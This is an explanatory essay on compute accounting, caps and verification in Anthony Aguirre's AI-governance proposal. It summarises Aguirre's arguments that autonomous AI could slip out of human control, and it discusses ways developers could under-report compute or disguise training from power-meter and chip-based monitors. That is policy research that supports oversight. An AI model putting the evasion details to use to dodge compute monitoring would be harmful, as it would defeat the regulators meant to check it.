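# Compute Accounting and Oversight in Anthony Aguirre's "Keep the Future Human"

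## What does the essay propose, and why does it start with counting computation?

Anthony Aguirre published *Keep the Future Human*, an essay on AI policy, in March 2025. Aguirre is a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that studies the effects of powerful technologies, especially AI. He argues that governments should prevent anyone from building AI that equals human experts across most fields and acts without supervision. He proposes that they do this through four measures: requiring developers to count and report the computation behind large AI models, capping that computation by law, making the developers of the most dangerous systems strictly liable for harm, and imposing safety rules that grow stricter with a system's capability. The idea of a hard limit has since reached a wider audience. In *Does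 intelligence need a hard cap?*, Newton (2026) reported "an emerging push" to restrict how smart language models may become.

### The basic concepts

A large AI model is a neural network, which is a long list of adjustable numbers and a recipe for using them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. During training, the developer's computers run data through the network and adjust the numbers to improve the outputs. Inference is running the trained network to produce outputs. Both consist mostly of additions and multiplications, so a developer can measure the size of either by counting operations. FLOP is the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number done per second. Training ends, so it has a total in FLOP. Inference continues as long as people use the model, and Aguirre limits its speed, in FLOP/s. The word "compute" covers both the computation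 and the hardware that performs it.

Aguirre's proposed ban on training begins at a total of 10^27 floating-point operations (FLOP). The RTX 4090, a top consumer graphics card when he was drafting the essay, performs about 3.3 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so it would have to run continuously for nearly 100,000 years to reach that total.

AGI usually stands for artificial general intelligence, and people disagree about what would qualify. Aguirre defines it as a system that combines strong autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out tasks of many steps, or take consequential actions, without significant human oversight. It has strong generality if it can do a wide range of tasks, including ones nobody specifically trained it for. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best and, if it is a general model, across a broad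 range of tasks. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is intelligent but narrow, and a self-driving car is autonomous but also narrow. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, was in his view general but not strongly autonomous or intelligent. In a podcast interview of July 2025, Clearer Thinking's *AI* (2025), he named autonomy as the most worrying of the three, because control consists of human input and an autonomous system can keep acting without it.

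Superintelligence is a stage beyond AGI, in which AI far exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. Aguirre describes AGI and superintelligence as lying behind "gates", and he calls the rules that would stop developers from going through them "gate closure".

Aguirre argues for closing the gates to AGI and superintelligence mainly because he doubts that people could control such systems. A system that thinks many times faster than its supervisors would have to wait what amounts to hours or days for each correction, so its operators would be tempted to let it decide for itself. Nobody knows how to make an AI system reliably care about what people want. Aguirre thinks even a perfectly obedient system would be dangerous, since rival governments would see its owner as a threat to their existence and would try to steal or destroy it. And because AI already helps to build better AI, he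 expects the step from AGI to superintelligence to be short. He thinks waiting would sacrifice little, because controllable systems, which he calls Tool AI, could deliver most of what people hope to get from AGI, though some benefits, such as cures for disease, would come more slowly. A reader who doubts any of this will see less need for the measures, but whether they would work is a separate question.

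### Why Aguirre would regulate hardware

Aguirre argues for regulating compute in *How to not build AGI*, the chapter of Keep the Future Human that contains his plan. He observes that developers know only one way to make powerful AI, which is to run enormous computations on deep neural networks. A government that wants to prevent powerful AI can therefore limit computation. He prefers this to outlawing dangerous capabilities directly because, he argues, a ban needs a clear definition and a practical test, and the capabilities of complex software are too unpredictable for either.

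Hardware is also easier to control than software. Anyone who has a program can easily copy it, and can alter it or send it abroad in seconds. The supply chain for AI chips, by contrast, has very few firms. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch the chips. Another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of them, and a handful of designers, including Nvidia, AMD and Google, account for most of the finished hardware. Aguirre concludes that once the law sets a limit, checking compliance would require a few large companies to cooperate and would not affect most computer users. Chips can also have security features that could let an outside party meter or block their use.

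Aguirre attaches a condition to the remaining premise, that compute is easy to measure. Regulators can count and audit it "with relatively little ambiguity once good rules for doing so are developed". Such rules did not exist in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had published some guidelines, but he thought they were not precise enough and included too little. The plan therefore opens with a counting standard. Without one, two honest developers could use different methods and report different totals for the same model, and each could interpret a legal limit on the total in its own way.

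Aguirre likens large amounts of compute to enriched uranium, which is also scarce, expensive and hard to produce. He told Clearer Thinking that the Non-Proliferation Treaty worked because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted it, and other countries gave up nuclear weapons in exchange for other benefits. In his view, the United States and China could play the same role for AI, provided each first decides, for selfish reasons, that it could not control a superintelligence.

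The comparison with uranium works well for the manufacture of advanced chips, where the bottleneck is arguably tighter than it ever was for uranium. It is weaker elsewhere. In an interview titled *on the compute governance era and what has to come after*, the interviewer began by telling Lennart Heim, a specialist in compute governance, that computer chips, unlike uranium, are everywhere. Aguirre would reply that ordinary chips don't matter, and the graphics card arithmetic supports him for now. Heim also hopes to limit access to supercomputers, which are far fewer than chips in general.

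Two other differences between compute and uranium are harder to answer. Physics fixes roughly how much uranium a bomb needs, whereas the compute needed for a given level of AI performance falls as algorithms improve. Aguirre cites an estimate that the computation needed for image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. Also, enriched uranium goes into one weapon, but a trained model is a file, and a thief who obtains it can make any number of copies, each of which needs only enough hardware to run. Control of chips is therefore strongest before and during training. Afterwards, the less hardware a model needs to run, the weaker that control is, which is one reason to limit inference as well.

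### What each measure takes from the count

The first measure is compute accounting. A standards body would define how to count the compute used to create a model and generate its outputs, and governments would require developers of large models to report the figures.

The caps are the second measure, and they depend entirely on the count. Governments would forbid any AI output that took more than 10^27 FLOP to produce, training included, and any system that runs faster than 10^20 FLOP/s. Regulators could adjust these starting values. No developer had trained a model with 10^27 FLOP when Aguirre wrote. He equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about a thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, so a system would need roughly 100,000 of them to reach the speed cap.

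The third measure, liability, relies less on the compute count. Strict liability makes a developer liable for harm even if nobody can prove carelessness. Aguirre would also make liability "joint and several", so that every company responsible for a harmful system is liable and the companies must divide the damages among themselves. These rules would cover systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, and executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Under a safe harbour, a developer would face only ordinary fault-based liability if it showed that its system uses little compute or is weak, narrow, passive, or reliably safe and controllable.

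Only the first of these safe harbours depends on the compute count. Aguirre sets its threshold at no more than a tenth of the caps, or at most 10^26 FLOP and 10^19 FLOP/s. It is also the easiest to claim, because the developer supplies credible estimates of its compute, while the other routes require a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough, which an agency or an accredited auditor must approve.

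The fourth measure sorts AI into five risk tiers, and the first four have nothing to do with FLOP. They depend on how many of the three properties a system has:

| Strong properties | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing |
| One | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| Two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
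| All three | Government approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees bounded risk, with a kill switch that users cannot remove |

The top tier covers any model above either cap. Aguirre would prohibit training or deploying such a model until an international agreement lifts the limit.

If governments adopted everything else but did not count computation, the plan would lose its caps and the top tier that depends on them, and so its flat prohibition on superintelligence. Regulators could instead limit how many chips may communicate at high speed, a cruder measure that Aguirre suggested in an earlier draft. That would restrict how fast a system computes but not its total computation, since a developer could run a permitted cluster for longer.

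Without compute accounting, most of the liability regime would remain, as would the lower tiers and the power Aguirre wants judges to have to halt dangerous work. Keep the Future Human says legislators could clarify liability for the riskiest systems immediately, without waiting for detailed standards. Smaller developers would lose the most, because they would have to argue that their systems are weak or narrow instead of citing a compute figure. The defences against AGI could still operate, but regulators would have to rely entirely on judgements about autonomy, generality and intelligence, where Aguirre admits that hard lines are difficult to draw.

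### How the plan changed between 2023 and 2025

Aguirre developed this arrangement in stages. His first draft, from November 2023, had a single gate, in front of what he then called superhuman general-purpose AI. He proposed to close it with caps on computation as the "first and foundational step". The caps were expressed in yottaFLOP (10^24 FLOP) for training and petaFLOP/s (10^15 FLOP/s) for inference, and his calculations assumed a speed limit of 10 petaFLOP/s. One reason he gave for regulating compute was that it can be counted. A footnote added that the total should include the compute used for preparing data and for any existing networks that went into the new one.

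In a 2024 revision, Aguirre placed the caps inside a licensing system and worked through an example that limited training to 10^26 FLOP and kept the inference limit at 10 petaFLOP/s. The example included a rudimentary form of oversight. Developers would register training runs above 10^25 FLOP in a government database, a "custodian" (the chip manufacturer, or a body that included it) would report how much computation its hardware had performed, and the agency would compare the two. These steps were all meant to enforce the caps. Accounting did not become a separate measure until March 2025, when Aguirre put it first on the list and gave it a technical appendix.

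The same revision raised the training cap tenfold and the speed cap ten-thousandfold. The speed cap probably rose so much because liability and the safety tiers now addressed some of the risks that the caps had been meant to limit. The old speed cap of 10 petaFLOP/s is roughly the speed of ten H100 chips, low enough to restrict systems well short of superintelligence. By 2025 Aguirre conceded that a compute limit is "a somewhat blunt tool" which, unless set quite low, would probably not prevent an AGI capable of serious social disruption. With other rules in place for AGI, he could set the caps high enough to stop only a runaway towards superintelligence.

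Aguirre ranked the measures more openly in the Clearer Thinking interview four months later. He called compute restrictions "a pretty blunt instrument", most useful "as sort of a backstop". He wants to rely mainly on safety standards that companies, governments and nonprofits write together. Liability comes second, to punish serious failures and push developers towards safer designs. He includes compute caps because he doubts that standards or liability will deter a company that expects superintelligence to bring it vast wealth and power. For that case he wants a limit that auditors can verify and governments can write into a treaty without arguing over definitions.

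Compute accounting comes first on Aguirre's list, though it mainly supports the compute cap, which he would rely on only after other measures had failed. The order is reasonable as a schedule because the cap needs an agreed and tested method of counting computation well before any developer approaches the limit.

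## How would the computation be counted and reported?

There was no standard way to measure the compute behind a trained model when Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler wrote *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Developers usually report the compute used in the model's own training run. Aguirre proposes a much wider count as an example in Appendix A of *Keep the Future Human*, and leaves the final rules to a standards body.

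### The definitions in Appendix A

Aguirre starts from a single output, such as a chatbot's answer, and works backwards. An earlier computation belongs to the answer's "compute causal graph" if changing its result could have changed the answer. The graph therefore includes the operations that produced the answer, the training run that set the model's weights, and any processing that prepared the training data. If another AI model wrote some of that data, the graph also includes the computation used to run that model and the computation that went into making it. The tracing stops only where "a human has provided a significant change to the input". A computation counts unless there is a clear reason to think it made no difference.

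Three quantities follow from the graph:

- Training Compute is the total, in FLOP, of everything in the causal graph of a trained network.
- Output Compute is the total for one output, including the Training Compute of every model involved.
- Inference Compute Rate is the compute that goes into the next output, divided by the time between outputs. Its unit is FLOP/s.

Suppose a model has a Training Compute of 10^26 FLOP and spends 10^15 FLOP on each reply, with ten seconds between replies. Its Inference Compute Rate is 10^14 FLOP/s. The Output Compute of the first reply is 10^26 plus 10^15 FLOP, so for ordinary replies like this one, Output Compute is almost the same as Training Compute.

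Aguirre allows shortcuts in simple cases. If people wrote all the training data, Training Compute is the figure developers already report. If a model runs at a steady rate, its Inference Compute Rate is roughly the speed of the chip cluster running it.

A developer who fine-tunes a model, or trains it further on more specialised material, adds the new computation to the original model's total. In distillation, where a smaller "student" model learns from a larger "teacher", the student's total includes the teacher's training. *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, a post by the research organisation Epoch AI with Google DeepMind staff, illustrates how efficient distillation can be with DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. The post explains that counting only the student's own training would have missed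 most of the computation behind it.

Developers also train many trial versions that they throw away. Aguirre leaves these out of the count if a person decided which version to keep. He gives no rule for an automated search, but his definition seems to include its failed trials, because their results determined which version was kept, with no human involved.

### A worked example

A company trains a teacher model with 4 × 10^26 FLOP. It spends 2 × 10^25 FLOP running the teacher to generate data, and trains a student on that data with another 3 × 10^25. The student's Training Compute is

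4 × 10^26 + 2 × 10^25 + 3 × 10^25 = 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP,

which is fifteen times its own training run. Now suppose the student generates data for a successor, the successor does the same, and every generation costs as much as the first. Each adds 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the model n generations after the teacher has a total of 4 × 10^26 + n × 5 × 10^25.

| Model | Own training run (FLOP) | Training Compute (FLOP) |
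|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 4 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 |
| 1st student | 3 × 10^25 | 4.5 × 10^26 |
| 2nd | 3 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^26 |
| 6th | 3 × 10^25 | 7 × 10^26 |
| 12th | 3 × 10^25 | 10^27 |

The twelfth student reaches Aguirre's cap and the thirteenth exceeds it, even though every training run after the teacher's used at most 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The total never falls unless people substantially change the data along the way. This accumulation suits a plan meant to stop AI from producing ever better AI, but it would also eventually outlaw a modest model at the end of a long chain of teachers and students.

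The causal graph is a set, so each computation counts once. If the company distils two students from the same teacher and then merges them, the merged model's total is 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Adding the two students' reported totals would give 9 × 10^26, because it would count the teacher's computation twice. Developers would therefore need to pass on a record of which computations went into a model, as well as the total.

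### What developers would have to report

Aguirre wants NIST, the US government's standards institute, to write the detailed standard first, and the international bodies ISO and IEEE to follow. Governments would then require developers to report the total FLOP used to train and operate every model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s. Each threshold is a hundredth of the corresponding cap.

At first, developers would send a regulator documented, good-faith estimates of their compute use every quarter. Eventually, every output would carry its total FLOP and its FLOP/s, with a cryptographic attestation (a statement signed by the chips about what they have run). Developers would also estimate the additional energy and money each output required. Aguirre gives no separate reason for these estimates, though a regulator could use them to spot implausible compute figures.

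The thousand H100 chips mentioned earlier run at roughly the threshold speed, as do about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which together cost about $5 million according to Keep the Future Human. A cluster running at 10^18 FLOP/s needs 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to perform 10^25 operations. Real clusters run below their peak speed, and at half of it the same chips would take about 231 days.

The two chip equivalents rest on different assumptions about precision, the number of bits a chip uses to represent each number. Chips work faster with fewer bits. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so 1,000 of them reach the threshold of 10^18. A B200 performs only about 2.25 × 10^15 at that precision, so roughly 440 of them would reach it. With 4-bit numbers, a B200 approaches 10^16, the speed Aguirre's figure implies. A company with 200 B200s would be well below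 the threshold at 16 bits and well above it at 4 bits.

Appendix A has no rule for numerical precision. The European Commission and the Frontier Model Forum both tell developers to count every operation equally, whatever its precision. That is enough for a finished training run, because the developer knows which operations it ran. But a cluster's maximum speed depends on the precision it uses, so regulators who want to know in advance whether it can exceed a speed limit would still have to decide which precision to assume.

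### Gaps in the definitions

The vaguest term in Appendix A is the "significant" human change that ends the count. Aguirre doesn't say whether correcting one in ten of the teacher's answers would be enough, or whether a person would have to rewrite them all. If employees' edits do qualify, the student's total in the example drops from 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP to 3 × 10^25. The student might then qualify for his safe harbour from strict liability, whose threshold could be anywhere up to 10^26 FLOP. Companies would therefore have an incentive to make the lightest edits that regulators would accept.

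Developers train models on text from the web, some of which AI models wrote. Under a strict reading of Aguirre's standard, a developer would have to count the compute used for all of those models, even though it cannot reliably identify their text and does not know how much compute its competitors used. The Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data for a similar reason. Aguirre's standard would probably need the same exemption, but a company could exploit it by publishing the teacher model's data before training the student model.

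Aguirre is also inconsistent about what the cap of 10^27 FLOP applies to. In the main text he limits the "total compute going into any AI model output", which is Output Compute, but in Appendices B and D he limits Training Compute. The difference is trivial for a short reply but large for an AI agent that works on one project for months, with each step building on the last. If the student in the example ran as such an agent, its Output Compute would reach 10^27 FLOP after about 64 days at the speed cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, or after about 17 years at 10^18 FLOP/s. A cap on Training Compute alone would not limit how long the agent could run.

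Output Compute also includes the compute used to produce the user's input. Suppose someone asks one model to answer an email that another model drafted, and each has a Training Compute of 6 × 10^26 FLOP. If the models have no training computation in common, the reply has an Output Compute of at least 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP. That is over the cap, and neither developer could have known it would be. A cap on Training Compute would be much easier to apply, but it would ignore any capability a system gains by running for longer.

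The speed limit raises a similar difficulty when a cluster serves many people. A cluster might run at 10^20 FLOP/s while holding a million conversations at once. Aguirre's shortcut uses the speed of the whole cluster, which puts the service at the cap, so a popular chatbot could become illegal by gaining users. If each conversation is measured separately, it runs at 10^14 FLOP/s, a millionth of the cap. But a regulator who always measured conversations separately would miss a million copies of a model working together on one project.

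The causal graph suggests adding computations together only when they affect one another. Cooperating copies would therefore be counted together, but strangers' conversations would not. To apply this rule, an auditor would have to know which copies exchange information, and a count of chips or operations would not show that.

Finally, Aguirre's examples cover AI-written data but not AI-written code or AI-run research. If a model writes the program that trains its successor, a change in that model's output could change the successor, so the definition includes the first model's Training Compute. The same applies if a model chooses which experiments to run. The Commission, by contrast, exempts compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research. That exemption, like Aguirre's for discarded trials, applies only if the experiments influence the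 finished model through a person. The more research developers hand over to AI, the less either exemption covers, and the more the count depends on whether a person who only approves AI-written code has changed it significantly.

### The rules that already exist

No government counts compute as broadly as Aguirre would. The table compares his proposal with the main existing rules.

| Rule | What triggers it | What developers must do | Status in December 2026 | Covers inference speed or totals? |
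|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | Training above 10^26 operations | Report to the federal government | Revoked | No |
| EU AI Act | Training above 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission of the total and how they estimated it | In force | No |
| California's SB 53 | Training above 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | Publish safety information and report serious incidents to the state | In force | No |
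| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier models from large developers | Publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | No |
| Frontier Model Forum's method | None | Nothing, as it is voluntary | Published May 2024 | No |
| Aguirre's proposal | 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s | Report both figures to a regulator each quarter | Not adopted | Yes |

The two state laws use model size mainly to decide whom to regulate. The duties they impose concern safety plans and incidents, so neither law would give a regulator the running totals that Aguirre wants. The 2023 order came closer. According to Epoch AI, developers following the standard approach to the order added up the compute used in pre-training (the main run on a large body of text) and post-training (which refines the result), but left out the compute used to generate synthetic data.

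The EU has the most developed counting rules. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", which brings additional safety duties. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will be crossed. Since developers plan their compute in advance, they may have to give notice before training begins. The notice gives the total compute to two significant figures and explains how it was calculated.

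The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to calculate that total. Developers can multiply the number of chips by the seconds of use, the chips' peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieved. For a common type of language model, they can instead multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data, and then by six. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP by this second method.

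The European Commission accepts compute estimates with an error of up to 30%. That is accurate enough for deciding which models deserve scrutiny, but not for enforcing a hard limit. At Aguirre's cap, a 30% error is 3 × 10^26 FLOP, ten times the compute used in the student's entire training run.

The Commission generally wants developers to count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. This includes compute used to generate synthetic data that is not public, even data they discard. But developers may leave out compute used to train a teacher model or reward models, which score a model's answers during training. They may also leave out safety tests, failed experiments and calculations repeated only to save memory.

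*Measuring Training Compute*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends narrower rules. It leaves out discarded versions and repeated calculations, and counts each separately trained model on its own. It accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. The paper does not mention synthetic data or distillation.

These choices produce very different totals for the student in the worked example. Aguirre's method gives 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The Commission's method gives 5 × 10^25, because it counts generating the data but not training the teacher. The Forum's method, like the standard count under the US order, gives about 3 × 10^25. Under the last three methods, the twelfth student would have the same total as the first.

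The Commission partly makes up for this by treating almost anything a company develops from its own model after the main training run as the same model. A student model that a company distils from its own teacher model may therefore still fall under the teacher's obligations, though one distilled from another company's model would more easily fall outside them.

Aguirre does not say who should report when many companies adapt the same model. Under his definitions, anyone who fine-tunes a model of 4 × 10^26 FLOP, however slightly, has a new model far above the reporting threshold. The European Commission generally holds a company responsible for a model it has modified only if the changes used more than a third of the original training compute. The Forum suggests that developers report only the best variant of each underlying model every six months. Aguirre's standard would need a similar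 rule to avoid many near-identical reports.

The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026, and three weeks later its AI Office sent them its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may also cover models that a company never releases.

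Even so, Europe has guidelines rather than the technical standard Aguirre has in mind. As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked Europe's standards bodies to write one for general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that month. Europe's threshold is also becoming outdated. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP within months, and that the Commission had not committed to raising the figure. Aguirre's reporting duty starts at the same number but would apply to many more models, because he also counts the computation used for a model's ancestors.

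## Could anyone check that the reported numbers are true?

Regulators currently take developers' compute figures on trust. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed policy in the EU, the United States and the UK and found that none had an independent technical way to check the figures. That may be tolerable while the figures only decide which companies must file safety reports. A cap would give developers a much stronger reason to underreport, because an accurate figure could force them to abandon a model. Aguirre therefore wants evidence from the chips themselves.

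### What the chips would do

Each chip would hold a private key, a secret number that the chip's owner cannot read. The chip would use the key to sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key could confirm which chip sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Keep the Future Human lists five controls that depend on these keys. A "governor", by default the company that sells the chips, would operate the controls.

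The governor could locate a chip by timing its replies. Suppose a station sends a chip a message and receives the signed reply 10 milliseconds later. Light travels about 3,000 km in that time, and the signal had to go both ways, so the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Aguirre's formula does not halve the distance, so it gives a looser limit of 3,000 km. Real signals travel more slowly than light in a vacuum, and network equipment adds delays, so the chip is usually much closer than the limit. Using several stations can narrow down its position.

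A chip could also have an approved list of other chips it may exchange data with. Training a large model requires very fast connections between chips, so the list would limit the size of the cluster. It could limit speed too, because a closed group of 100,000 H100s could not exceed Aguirre's speed cap.

A metered licence would let a chip perform a fixed amount of computation, after which it would need new permission. If each licence covered 10^23 FLOP, a cluster running at 10^18 FLOP/s would need a new one about every 28 hours, and the governor could stop the work by declining to issue it. Counting the licences would also give an upper limit on how much computation the cluster had done. Several governors could share the power to issue licences, for example by requiring signatures from any three out of five.

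Finally, in attested training, the chips would sign a record of the code, data and amount of compute that produced a model. This is the only one of the five controls that connects computation to a particular model, which matters because Aguirre's caps apply to models and their outputs.

Aguirre believes that current chips already have the hardware for a first version. He points out that Apple can lock a stolen phone remotely and that Intel sells processors with features that customers can pay to unlock later. Ansari's ratings from April 2026 suggest that the full versions are much further away:

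| Feature | Available in products | Still a design | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed messages | Nvidia's H100 has a built-in key and can sign reports about its software | Protection from a state that has the chip in its possession | Near-term for commercial security; needs research for protection from states |
| Location by timing | H100 security features that could support it | A location service with strong protection against tampering | Near-term in software; needs research in hardware |
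| Approved list of chips | Fast links within a group of chips | A hardware block on fast links to other chips | Speculative |
| Metered licences | Counters that track a chip's FLOP | A secure meter that can stop the chip | Needs research |
| Speed limit | None | An approved list or a separate limiter | Not rated separately |
| Attested training | Signed reports from single chips | Proof that covers an entire training run | Needs research |

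Nvidia designed the existing FLOP counters for debugging, so they offer little protection against an owner who wants to change the reading. Ansari cites an estimate that secure on-chip controls would take leading chip firms 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. If the firms had started when Aguirre published his essay, the controls would become widespread between late 2030 and early 2033.

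### From a US pause to an international agency

Appendix B of Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) gives an example of how governments could introduce these controls. First, the US government would cite national security and ask companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. The request would cover companies based in the United States, doing business there or using chips made there. The government would urge other countries to do the same and warn that it might lift the pause if they refused.

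Within about a year, US rules would replace the request. As in Aguirre's 2024 draft, companies would register training runs above 10^25 FLOP in a government database, and a custodian, such as the chip manufacturer, would report the total computation on its hardware. Hardware makers would have to add controls to their chips, at first mostly through software updates. Any cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s would send usage data to a remote governor and need regular permission from it to continue.

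The United States, China and other countries that can make advanced chips would then negotiate an agreement and create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Custodians would report to this agency as well as to their own governments, and later the hardware would report to it directly. Members would restrict exports of high-end chips to countries that stayed out. The agency and its members would agree on limits, which the members would then write into law. The agency could lower the limits as algorithms improved, or raise them if developers could prove their systems were safe.

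Under the proposal as written, the developers' figures would not match the custodians' even if everyone were honest. The database lists only large training runs, while a custodian's total also includes small runs, experiments and inference. To reconcile the two, operators would have to declare everything their hardware did.

### How inspectors could check a declaration

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) examined how governments could check such declarations when an operator uses thousands of chips for months. An inspector would have to establish that the operator had described its work truthfully, that this work followed the rules, that its known data centres did nothing else, and that it had no hidden data centres. An operator could cheat by defeating any one of these checks, so the system is about as reliable as the weakest of them.

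The paper proposes six sources of evidence, or "layers":

1. security features inside the AI chips
2. network taps that record data passing between chips
3. sensors that measure physical quantities such as power use
4. whistleblower programmes
5. interviews with staff
6. national intelligence agencies

Each layer, if fully developed, could support all four checks. The layers are largely independent, so a government could combine several and rely on the others if one failed.

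The third layer includes facility-level accounting. The inspector uses sensor readings to estimate how much computing a data centre did, then checks whether the declared workloads account for nearly all of it. The unexplained remainder can still be large. At peak speed, 100,000 H100s could perform about 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. An inspector who accounted for 95% of that would leave 1.6 × 10^26 unexplained, which is 16 times Aguirre's reporting threshold and about a sixth of his cap. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend external sensors mainly where such errors would matter little.

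Facility-level accounting also depends on the declarations being true. Inspectors could test them by re-running samples of the work. A developer would save copies of its model at intervals during training. Inspectors would choose some intervals at random, repeat the declared steps from the copy saved at the start of each, and check whether the result matched the next copy, allowing for small differences between runs. They would need a computer cluster that both sides trusted.

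Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but they think an operator could probably get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They doubt that the security features in current AI chips are robust, and hardware flaws often cannot be repaired after manufacture. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Inspectors could instead add external sensors to existing chips, but accurate readings might require one sensor per chip, which would mean millions of sensors.

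Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology. They work because large groups are hard to keep silent, and hundreds of people contribute to a leading model. OpenAI credited 287 people for GPT-4. Baker and colleagues warn that these checks will weaken as AI takes over more of the engineering.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that inspections can also make up for immature technology. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Governments could start immediately if they agreed to give each other access. Remote location checks would be less intrusive, but they depend on keeping each chip's private key secret, which Scher and Thiergart consider the main security problem.

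They also describe a way to prevent large training runs without measuring them. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry a chatbot's text but not the far larger amounts of data that chips exchange during training. This would probably need only minor changes to existing equipment, while most of the other methods they examined would take years of research.

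### Experiments with power meters and network taps

Researchers began to test some of these ideas in 2026. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained or ran 17 language models or did one of 25 things unrelated to AI, such as sitting idle. A program that learned from these recordings could tell training, inference and other work apart with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not encountered. Training was easiest to recognise when the chip updated the model's weights, because its power use briefly dropped. The experiment used only one chip, and an inspector would need physical access to install the probe.

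A meter on a whole building's power supply would be more practical. During training, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for this rhythm in simulated data. Their method detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

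These figures apply to five-minute recordings. A day contains 288 of them, so a building that never trained a model would still cause about three false alarms a day unless the inspector combined the results. Other equipment with a similar rhythm could also trigger the detector, and nobody has yet tried it on a real data centre. Still, Ansari had noted in April that no published study gave a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use, and by October a simulated rate was available.

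In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a method that needs no examples of forbidden work. The inspector records the electric current a chip draws during permitted work, then looks for later current that differs from the recording. Kimpson collected 23.4 hours of data from one H200 running a small, 168-million-parameter model. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training. It also caught all 188 episodes of training Kimpson inserted into permitted work, typically within three seconds.

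The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, but if 100,000 chips each raised false alarms at that rate, inspectors would receive more than 11,000 an hour. The original recording is a more serious weakness. If it is incomplete or contaminated, the monitor can fail to detect training without any sign that something is wrong.

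The researchers also tested cases where operators try to disguise their training. Disguising it lowered detection in some experiments and usually made the training slower or more expensive.

Power readings do not reveal what a model learned or produced. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) sets out a design for a device for checking the data that enters and leaves a data centre. The device would compute hashes of all this traffic, short codes that change if anyone alters the data. The inspector would keep the hashes and the operator would keep the data. Later the inspector could choose some hashes at random and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility for checking.

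If a fraction p of the records is false, k random checks will find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 3,200 checks, an inspector has a 96% chance of catching an operator who falsifies one record in a thousand, however much data there is. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, but it is still only a design. It does not cover hidden data centres, and inspectors would need another method to re-run the work behind the data.

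### From detecting training to certifying a total

None of these experiments measured how many operations a chip performed. An inspector who knows that a chip trained a model for an hour must also know how the chip did the work, including the numerical precision it used, to estimate the total FLOP. Baker and colleagues list modelling workloads, which inspectors would need to do for such estimates, among the unsolved problems.

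Even an exact total for a building would not give Aguirre's Training Compute. In the earlier worked example, inspectors using sensors in the building where the company trained the first student could confirm only a fifteenth of the student's total. Most of the rest was used to train the teacher, perhaps years earlier and in another company's data centre. Inspectors would need an attested record for the teacher and for any model that had contributed to it, and models trained before the system existed would have none. Sensor readings also could not show whether a person had changed the training data "significantly". For these parts of the count, inspectors would have to rely on documents and interviews.

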